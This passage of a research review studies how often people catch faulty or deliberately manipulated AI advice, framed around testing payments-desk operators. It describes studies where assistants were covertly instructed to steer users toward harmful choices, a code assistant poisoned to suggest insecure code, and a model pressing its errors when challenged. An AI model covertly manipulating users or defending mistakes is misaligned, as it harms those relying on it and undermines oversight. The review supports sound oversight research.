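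But four participants gave the chatbot very low trust ratings and still followed its instructions to complete the task. One of them had little confidence in the firewall instructions but had never configured a firewall and did not know what else to do. An operator in the same position on the payments desk would have released the £18,000.

The reasons for distrust were also mixed. One participant turned against the chatbot after trying its firewall directions in the wrong program, and another disliked AI in general. Both would count as hits, though neither had found the fault in the advice. Trust could also rise for irrelevant reasons. One participant rated the bad chatbot higher after it gave accurate directions to the screen-lock setting, even though it was advising them to switch the lock off. When participants gave the middle rating of three, the researchers used their comments and actions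 to decide whether they trusted the chatbot. The trust figures therefore partly reflect behaviour, which makes them less useful for showing how trust and behaviour differ.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between people's opinions of an adviser and their decisions to follow its advice. In this controlled experiment, participants had an AI adviser that was either right or wrong on each of four reasoning questions. On a fifth question, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given with high confidence. Participants who never learned the correct answers rated the adviser's deceptiveness differently depending on its record. But the adviser with a perfect record changed their answers 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong changed them 48% of the time,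 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Testers can learn a little more by measuring confidence. In an analysis across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people with a correct answer were harder to mislead if they were more sure of it. But their model predicted that the AI would still talk people out of a correct answer 60% of the time when they were 90% confident, compared with 82% at 50% confidence. Operators can also remain confident after missing faults.

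Review time is also hard to interpret. Longer reviews were associated with success in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, but in an airport-screening experiment, instructions to be stricter raised the average time for correctly clearing a harmless bag from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds without making screeners better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. The one clear use of review time is to rule out checks that would have taken longer. For example, an operator who approves an invoice in two seconds can't have opened the supplier's record and compared the account numbers. A long review might involve careful checking, confusion or a break.

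### Equal performance, different standards

An agent can change how much evidence people require without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with 290 people in the UK. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether several of them shared a given theme. They did ten trials with feedback and ten without. A control group worked alone. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one also had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

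The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in overall accuracy or d'. But all three groups that received recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the control group's, meaning they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The group with tools but no recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group. People who received only a recommendation were the fastest, averaging 28.9 seconds, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5.

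A hit in this study means correctly saying that a theme is present. The closest equivalent on the payments desk would be an operator who needs less evidence to believe that a bank account is genuine. Because the payments exercise treats fraud as the thing to detect, the same change would appear there as a higher c, with more misses and fewer false alarms. Testers who looked only at accuracy could overlook it.

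People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not affect the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. The evidence for this is limited, because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, and ten trials in each phase give only a rough estimate of any one person's d' and c. Finding no difference in accuracy also doesn't prove that accuracy was equal. Still, the result gives testers a good reason to have some operators review the same invoices without the agent's recommendation. If d' stays about the same but c rises when the recommendation is present, the agent has made operators more willing to approve payments without making them worse at telling good ones from bad.

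### When d' gives the wrong answer

The formula for d' assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and baggage screening shows what happens when they are not. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had professional screeners inspect 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. The screeners inspected half of the images as usual. For the rest, they could clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless.

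Among the 21 screeners who became stricter under this instruction, the hit rate for items familiar from training rose from 79% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 25%. A change in threshold alone should have left d′ unchanged, but it fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for these items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for unfamiliar ones. The screeners had probably not become worse at the job, because they took longer and eye-tracking showed that they looked at the prohibited items about as often as before. A′, a popular alternative to d′, had the same problem.

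A likely explanation is that prohibited items vary a lot in difficulty. A gun seen from the side is easy to recognise, while an unfamiliar knife seen end-on is not, so bags with prohibited items produce a wider spread of suspicion than harmless ones. When screeners lower their threshold, they then gain fewer hits than the equal-width model predicts, and d' falls. Another measure, d_a, allows for this:

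d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the clean curve divided by the spread of the planted curve. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. With s set to 0.6, based on earlier research, d_a hardly changed when the screeners became stricter. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s from the screeners' confidence in each decision and got an average of 0.54.

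This could change the verdict on the two payments operators. With s at 0.5, d_a is about 1.47 for A and 1.92 for B, so B now looks clearly better. If A became strict enough to hold 51 clean invoices, as B did, A would catch about 36 planted cases under the equal-width model, the same as B, but only about 33 with s at 0.5. B's extra catches would then come partly from better judgement, although a gap of three cases in 40 could easily be luck.

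An s of 0.5 may not be right for invoices. Sterchi and colleagues warn that s may vary even between baggage-screening tasks, and recommend calculating d_a with s at both 0.5 and 1. If both values give the same ranking, the testers can be more confident in it. If the rankings differ, as they do for A and B, the testers should report that the exercise did not establish who was better. This problem could well arise on the payments desk, where planted cases also range from crude to subtle.

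Testers can avoid choosing a value for s by asking operators to rate how suspicious each case is. A four-point scale gives three cut-offs, each with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and the area under it summarises performance across all the cut-offs. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, including some planted errors. At the chosen cut-off, they caught 44% of the planted errors, with a 10% false-alarm rate. The area under the curve was 0.77, meaning that for a randomly chosen pair of one planted error and one correct judgement, the experts would agree less with the error 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. However, asking operators to rate their suspicion of every invoice prompts them to be suspicious, so this method is better suited to a separate session after the main exercise.

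In a small exercise, an operator may catch every planted case or raise no false alarms, which makes z infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted cases, and to do the same for false alarms and clean cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this remedy when measuring whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. With only five planted cases, an operator who catches all five has an adjusted hit rate of 92%, and one who catches four has 75%. That single invoice changes d' by about 0.7, far more than the difference between A and B. Five cases per person can contribute to a result for the whole desk, but they are too few to rank individual operators.

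Even when measuring the whole desk, testers should calculate d' for each operator before averaging, if there are enough cases. Combining the raw counts for A and B gives a d' of about 1.65, lower than either of them achieved alone, because the difference between their thresholds then looks like inconsistency in a single operator.

### What to report

Sterchi and colleagues advise starting with the hit rate and false-alarm rate, because these need no assumptions about bell curves. Often they are enough. If one operator catches more planted cases and raises fewer false alarms than another, d' adds little. For an exercise like the one on the payments desk, a useful minimum would be:

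- **The counts.** Give the numbers of planted and clean cases and all four outcomes for each operator, so that readers can calculate any other measure themselves.
- **The scoring rules.** State what counted as a flag, including how the testers treated unsure answers and invoices left for a colleague. *Socially fluent AI*, for example, left "Not sure" answers out of its d' calculation.
- **Results by type of case.** The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of planted false positives but only 40% of planted false negatives. The payments desk should likewise separate false assurances from missing warnings.
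- **Sensitivity and criterion.** Give d' and c, any correction for rates of 0% or 100%, and d_a with s at 0.5 if the comparison between operators matters.
- **Time to detection.** Measure from the moment the recommendation appears to the moment the operator flags it.
- **Reporting.** Give the share of planted cases that the operator reported to someone who could investigate the agent, and how long that took.

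An average time to detection can mislead because it leaves out the cases that nobody caught. An operator who spots only the three crudest fakes, each within a minute, could look faster than one who finds 30. A better measure is the share of all planted cases caught by certain deadlines, such as within five minutes and before the bank's daily cut-off. If payments leave at five o'clock, an operator who flags a case at half past five is too late to stop the payment, even though the log records a flag.

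Testers should count reports to the security team separately from hits. Suppose A holds 28 planted invoices but reports only two, the first at the end of the shift. A's hit rate is still 70%, but a real attacker would have had all day to try the other operators. Testers should therefore also record how many planted cases the whole desk approved before the first report.

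## How often do people catch faulty advice from an AI, and does expertise help?

In experiments so far, people have caught anywhere from less than a tenth to about three quarters of faulty AI advice, and a single study produced both figures. There is no typical rate to plan around, and the studies differ in the faults researchers planted, the responses they counted as a catch and the comparisons they made. Some compared people given faulty advice with people given sound advice, while others compared them with people who had no AI. An organisation deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know how people do without one, because only that shows whether bad advice is worse than no advice. Few researchers counted false alarms, although readers can sometimes work them out from the published results.

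The evidence on expertise is mixed, but knowing the task seems to help more than knowing about AI.

### Programmers and hidden defects

The most detailed evidence comes from the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 participants were each given six short Python tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed in two, and in the other two had a silent defect, meaning one that the supplied checks missed. For example, its code for a gym timetable merged back-to-back classes into one, and its code for a billing task ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

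Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first solutions had performed. Participants went beyond the compulsory check about 92% of the time in both rounds, but more of their checks in the second round targeted a real risk in the task. They also recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone had already done one round before starting the second.

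Participants' confidence was a very poor guide to whether they had resolved a defect. After each task, they rated from one to five how sure they were that their code met every requirement. They gave a four or a five in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they failed to resolve the defect. Average confidence was 4.1 on the timetable task, where only one of 12 participants resolved the defect, and 4.5 on the billing task, where nine of 12 did. Average confidence on tasks with silent defects hardly changed after participants saw their first results, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

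Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better. Their ratings averaged 4.1 when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. Of the sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ten gave a higher rating to the task in which they succeeded. But the ratings were useful only for comparing a person's tasks with each other. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend longer or run more code than anyone else. On the payments desk, testers could use the question to see when an operator's checking slackens, but not to decide which operator checks best.

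Participants seemed more alert right after a visible failure than one correct task later, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But the effect did not show up overall. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

Each participant also received correct code in two tasks, but the researchers do not report how often participants rejected this code or broke it while trying to improve it. Without these figures, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate, and the improvement in the second round could reflect better judgement, more suspicion or both. Participants might also have tried harder with code that mattered to them. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to need as much effort.

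### Checking what an agent did on the web

An operator often sees an agent's work only after the agent has finished. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this situation with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that keeps a trace (a record of its steps with screenshots). They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. The researchers planted no faults because the agent made enough mistakes on its own. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common mistake, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the price for a child when it could not find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed the trace when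 it listed three items in a shopping basket that held only two.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers, two thirds of which were wrong, using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

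Participants in this study also judged correct answers, accepting 92% of them with the flowchart, 83% with the linked text and 100% with the checklist. They therefore caught the most faulty answers and rejected the fewest correct ones with the checklist. But there were only 12 judgements of correct answers for each summary, and each summary came with different questions, so the checklist may have had easier ones. Participants also took longer with the checklist, spending nearly nine minutes on each answer, compared with about six and a half with either of the others.

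The third study allowed a fairer comparison, because the researchers balanced the questions between two displays. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four answers with the ordinary trace and four with an improved version that included the checklist. They were right 72.9% of the time with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the improved one.

Working back from the published averages shows that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either trace, but they rejected two of 24 correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the improved one. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the improved one. A company that chose the improved trace for its higher accuracy would have quicker, more confident operators who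 caught no more errors.

### A poisoned code assistant

An older experiment came closer to an attack than the Magentic-UI studies, in which no one had planted the agent's mistakes. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 30 professional developers write code to encrypt personal data, search a database and look up internet addresses. Ten used a tool that wrote code from a description in English, ten used a tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Without telling the developers, the researchers had "poisoned" both tools by training them on insecure examples, so that the tools suggested insecure code for these tasks.

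The researchers then checked the finished code for four security flaws. The table gives the share of developers in each group whose code had each flaw and, in brackets, the share who had taken it from the tool's suggestion.

| Flaw | Tool that wrote code | Tool that completed code | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
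| Database open to attack | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System commands open to attack | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Nine of ten developers with the code-writing tool accepted its insecure database code, but nine of ten developers without AI made the same mistake themselves. Without that comparison group, the result would look like a serious failure of oversight. The poisoned tool does seem to have made a large difference for the encryption method.

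The experiment had no group with an unpoisoned tool. Ordinary code assistants of the time also suggested insecure code fairly often, so some of the harm may have come from using an AI assistant at all. The researchers also didn't count how often developers rejected sound suggestions.

The lower figures for the completion tool are also poor evidence that its users noticed anything. Many of them pasted in code from the web, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted a complete piece of code. Others copied code by typing it out and ignored the suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write. An operator can likewise avoid a planted case by working in a way that never triggers it.

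### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Several experiments have tested whether doctors catch faulty AI advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave 22 of the doctors the original recommendations and the other 22 a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

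Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

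These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected diagnoses only in the cases that contained them, the doctors still reached the right diagnosis in roughly 62% of those cases. This is a rough estimate of how often they avoided the error, not of how often they detected it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses probably came from doctors who never saw the faulty advice.

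The trial clearly shows that doctors did worse with faulty advice than with good advice. It had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have alone. The scores also don't show how often doctors rejected good advice.

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had already found a similar effect among radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

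The researchers reported how often the radiologists gave the right rating after a correct suggestion and after a wrong one. A radiologist who gave the wrong rating after a correct suggestion must have rejected good advice, so these figures also show how often that happened.

| Radiologists | Departed from a correct suggestion | Gave the right rating despite a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 19.8% |
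| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were about as likely to depart from a correct suggestion as to correct a wrong one. If we treat these two rates as the false-alarm rate and the hit rate, d' was about zero for the inexperienced radiologists, roughly 0.2 for the moderately experienced and roughly 0.8 for the very experienced. The true values may be higher, because rejecting a wrong suggestion but then choosing another wrong rating would not count as a hit here.

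Sánchez points out that the AI in this experiment was simulated and made errors far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that radiologists can be misled than of how often they are misled in practice.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem, such as a duplicate invoice on the payments desk, which they then miss too. Sánchez describes a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. Because the same readers worked under both conditions, this is better evidence that people can do worse with a faulty system than with none. However, the study was small, and the researchers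 deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

People can do badly when an AI is wrong and still benefit from it overall. Sánchez also reports a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. Presumably the AI helped readers find more cancers than it caused them to miss. That balance could change if an attacker chose which cases the AI got wrong.

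### Cadets and the public

Armies worry about the same problem, because an officer may have only seconds to decide whether to accept an AI's identification of a target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

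Participants saw an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. Their main analysis covered the AI's recommendations in the easier rounds, where participants could see every feature they needed to check the answer.

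Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that 18.2% of the public's answers and 8.3% of the cadets' switched to the wrong identification.

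The researchers tried to measure how often people rejected good advice. They report that the public did so in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that the cadets were less gullible but just as reluctant to accept help. These percentages probably overstate how often either group rejected good advice, and they can't be used as false-alarm rates. The researchers counted participants as rejecting advice if they kept their first answer. They say they limited the analysis to cases where the AI disagreed with that answer, but the number of trials matches what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. In that case, someone who had already answered correctly, and whom the AI then agreed with, would have been counted as rejecting the advice despite having no reason to switch.

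The cadets' advantage may not come from their military education. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, little better than guessing. Many of the public may have misunderstood the task or put little effort into it. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill or effort. The cadets also received a small course bonus for taking part. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had much less experience with AI tools.

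Neither group treated the AI very differently from a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. Some of the automation bias reported in these studies may therefore be a general readiness to take advice when unsure. An operator who approves a fraudulent payment on the agent's recommendation might also have approved it if a colleague had recommended it.

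The cadets did respond to how well tested the source was said to be, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. This is sensible if the description is true, but it would not protect an operator if an attacker is now influencing an agent with an excellent record.

### Task skill and experience with AI

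"Expertise" can mean skill in the task itself, familiarity with AI tools, or training in how to use them. Study results differ among the three.

| Study | Skill or experience in the task | Experience with AI or training in it |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Better Python programmers resolved more silent defects. | People with more experience of AI agents did no better. |
| Oh and colleagues | Security specialists and longer-serving developers did no better overall. | No comparison. |
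| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. | No comparison. |
| Qazi and colleagues | No comparison by skill in the published summary. | Doctors with 20 hours of AI training were still misled. There was no untrained group. |
| Kahn and colleagues | Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. | Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict it either, although cadets did better than the public. |

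The radiologists provide the best evidence that task skill helps. Those with more experience overcame wrong suggestions more often but departed from correct ones at almost the same rate, so they were not simply more inclined to reject advice. In the programming study, self-described Python beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend is plausible, but it rests on six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and one more resolved defect would have raised the advanced group's rate by seven points. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people who knew more about the task also had a higher d'.

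By contrast, Oh and colleagues concluded from the poisoned-assistant experiment that security specialists were not necessarily better at handling the attack. Their results were mixed, with the specialists doing better than the other developers with one tool and much worse with the other. With the code-writing tool, the four specialists accepted 11 of 16 insecure suggestions, while the six other developers accepted 22 of 24. With the code-completion tool, the specialists accepted 9 of 16 and the others only 4 of 24. The other developers avoided most of the completion tool's insecure suggestions without knowing that anything was wrong with them, probably because they relied more on examples from the web, which happened to be secure.

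The specialists may also have known less than their job titles suggested. Most had heard of the relevant attacks but were unfamiliar with secure ways of using encryption. Someone can work in computer security for years without learning how to choose an encryption key. Similarly, an experienced accounts clerk may never have dealt with a fraudulent change of bank details. Knowing about the particular fault helps an operator, but job titles and years of service are not reliable signs of that knowledge. Oh and colleagues found no significant relationship between years of programming and resistance to the poisoned suggestions.

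Knowledge doesn't help an operator who has no time to apply it. One security specialist told the researchers that he was too rushed to make his code secure. Another tried to replace the tool's fixed encryption key with a random one, ran into errors, and accepted the fixed key as time ran out. In an operator test, this would count as noticing the problem but not refusing the advice. A third developer, who was not a specialist, ignored the tool on one task and wrote secure code. She said that if she had started with the tool, she would not have considered other solutions.

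There is less evidence that experience with AI helps. In the programming study, people who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents were neither more thorough nor more successful than people who rarely did. In the aircraft study, an index of people's AI knowledge, familiarity and experience did not predict who followed wrong advice. That result is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that the cadets did better because of their AI education, though the index may not have measured what West Point teaches, which includes making decisions under pressure.

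The cadets had received some AI training and resisted wrong advice better than the public, while the Pakistani doctors had also received some and were still misled. Both results could be true, because training might halve the harm done by faulty advice and still leave a lot of it. The cadet study compared trained people with untrained people but could not isolate the effect of training, and the doctors' trial randomly assigned the errors but trained everyone. To measure that effect, researchers would need to assign training at random, give both the trained and untrained groups a mixture of sound and faulty advice, and count false alarms.

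Until someone does that, the payments company would do better to rely on staff who know what a genuine change of bank account looks like than on staff who have taken a course on language models. But it can't let operators put themselves forward based on how confident they feel, because less experienced people in the programming study resolved fewer defects but were no less sure of their work. In the laptop-chatbot study, most participants followed at least some bad advice, which shows how little protection people have when they know nothing about the subject.

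The company also can't assume that its experts will keep their skills. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. The result is still a good reason for the payments desk to occasionally give its most experienced operators some invoices without the agent's recommendation and check whether they still find the faults.

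## Is deliberately manipulated advice harder to spot than an honest mistake?

Many of the faults in those experiments were the AI's own mistakes or imitations of them written by researchers. An attacker can instead pick the invoice the operator is least able to check and supply a reason for paying it. People also judge advice by how it looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

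But deliberate manipulation might also be easier to spot. When the agent misreads a scan, it writes its usual note and only the amount is wrong. An attacker who wants to persuade the operator has to write something, and that text can sound odd. The operator may find the note more suspicious than anything else on the screen if it urges them to release a payment at once or explains why the usual check doesn't apply today.

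Honest mistakes can come with pressure too. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 management consultants who worked with a language model. When they challenged its analysis, the model argued more forcefully instead of reconsidering. An operator could therefore meet as much persuasion when questioning a mistaken recommendation as when questioning a fraudulent one.

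Each experiment so far tests part of the difference between mistakes and manipulation. The results suggest, but do not prove, that an attacker gains more from choosing the right case than from clever wording.

### What an attacker can choose

*Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) sets out a theory of when an attack on a person working with an AI succeeds. Adversarial attacks alter an AI's input so that it gives a wrong answer, and researchers usually study them as if nobody checked that answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan searched 9,275 papers on such attacks and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people involved.

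In this theory, how closely people check advice depends on their confidence in their own judgement, what is at stake, how hard the task is and how much time they have. When little is at stake, they accept advice with little checking. When a lot is at stake and they have time, they look closely, so the attacker needs a subtler manipulation. When a lot is at stake and time is short, they may simply follow the AI. The same staff on the payments desk could check the same agent's advice carefully after lunch and simply follow it as the five o'clock cut-off approaches.

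A run of good advice from an agent leads people to relax, while a few conspicuous errors lead them to stop relying on it, which ends the attacker's influence. Attacking more often can therefore be self-defeating. In the researchers' simulations, a few well-timed attacks could have more influence than frequent ones. However, the simulated people followed rules the researchers had written, so this result illustrates the theory and is not evidence about real operators.

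### Explanations written to mislead

The same three researchers later tested part of this on people. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 participants 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right and had valid explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had explanations defending them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from one to seven and said what they based their rating on.

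The researchers varied the explanations' kind of reasoning, type of evidence, tone and visual presentation, producing 126 combinations. Wrong answers earned the most trust when the explanation resembled sober expert writing, with a neutral tone and apparent evidence. Flattery and emotional language generally earned less trust. The ranking of individual combinations is rough, because each one received only about 49 ratings for wrong answers.

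The main finding was that participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59, in the roughly 65% of ratings they said they had based on the explanation. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably have said they relied on their own knowledge, so this comparison would exclude their rating. Ratings based on prior knowledge averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, right answers scored a modest 0.37 points higher.

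The difficulty of the question mattered much more. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. Trust also varied by subject. In mathematics and logic, wrong answers scored about a point lower than right ones, but in biology and medicine they scored higher, at 5.10 against 4.76. The small differences are less certain than they look because the researchers treated the ratings as independent, although each participant gave 40 of them.

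These results support the idea that an attacker should prefer cases that people can't easily check. They don't show that deliberate deception is harder to spot than a mistake, because they come from comparing wrong answers with right ones. Isolating the effect of the misleading explanation would have required comparing it with an ordinary explanation for the same wrong answer.

Participants also gave a trust rating without having to accept or reject anything, so an average of 4.5 out of seven does not show how many would have accepted the advice. In the laptop-chatbot study, some people gave very low trust ratings and followed the advice anyway, so the number who would act on a wrong answer could be higher or lower than the ratings suggest.

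### Hidden motives and psychological tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to measuring choices. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was designed to help, and another to covertly steer people towards a particular harmful option. The third was designed to do the same steering, but was given a list of established psychological tactics.

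Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that might not exist and one with costly subscription fees. Participants rated all four options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

In the financial scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 60% with the one that also had tactics. With the neutral assistant, they did so in 28% of cases according to the paper's results section, or 36% according to its summary. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% with each of the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one. Adding tactics to the hidden aim therefore made almost no difference to how often participants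 shifted to a harmful option.

The tactics may even have raised suspicion. The researchers did not ask participants whether the assistant had ulterior motives, but some mentioned signs of them. In the financial scenarios, 13% did so with the manipulative assistant, 29% with the manipulative assistant that also had tactics, and none with the neutral one. Each group had only about 38 people, so the difference between the two manipulative assistants could be chance. In the emotional scenarios, such comments were rarer, and their frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. Even in the most suspicious group, about seven in ten people mentioned no signs of ulterior motives, and 79% found the assistant helpful.

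A much larger experiment had similar results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal but no such instruction, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

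In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers asked for them and 8.8% when they did not. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's opinions on policy and getting them to sign a petition. The instruction to manipulate did help on some measures in the other subjects, such as getting people to switch their preferred supplement. But most of the time it made no detectable difference.

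Neither experiment measured how an honestly mistaken assistant would have affected participants. Sabour and colleagues compared manipulation with an assistant that was trying to help, and Akbulut and colleagues compared it with static on-screen information cards that also favoured one side. The participants were choosing for themselves, often in invented situations, and had no duty to check the advice for an employer. The main lesson for the payments desk is that a planted note full of urgency and flattery may be easier to catch than one that calmly gives a wrong conclusion, and no more effective on the people who miss it.

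### Websites with manipulative designs

People also seem better at resisting obvious pressure than at finding what someone has hidden. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* reports an experiment in which 22 people used 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative feature. They did eight tasks themselves and oversaw an OpenAI web agent on the other eight. For those, they watched a recording of the agent at work and could pause it, let it continue or skip the rest if they disagreed with its actions.

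The table shows how often people avoided some of the manipulations. Each percentage is based on about ten to 12 people.

| Manipulative feature | Working alone | Overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | 100% | 100% |
| Making people feel ashamed to decline | 100% | 100% |
| False claims of scarcity or popularity | 91% | 100% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Harmful setting already selected | 33% | 80% |
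| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information disguised or buried | 20% | 33% |

Everyone resisted the false urgency and the shaming, but most people working alone missed buried information and harmful default settings. Some had scanned the page for anything that stood out. Others accepted registration because real websites often require it. People have no reason to question a manipulation that looks like normal practice, and a change to a supplier's bank details that looked routine would be hard for the payments desk to spot for the same reason.

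Overseeing an agent improved the results overall, with the simple average across the 16 features rising from 72% to 85%. The researchers say people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two.

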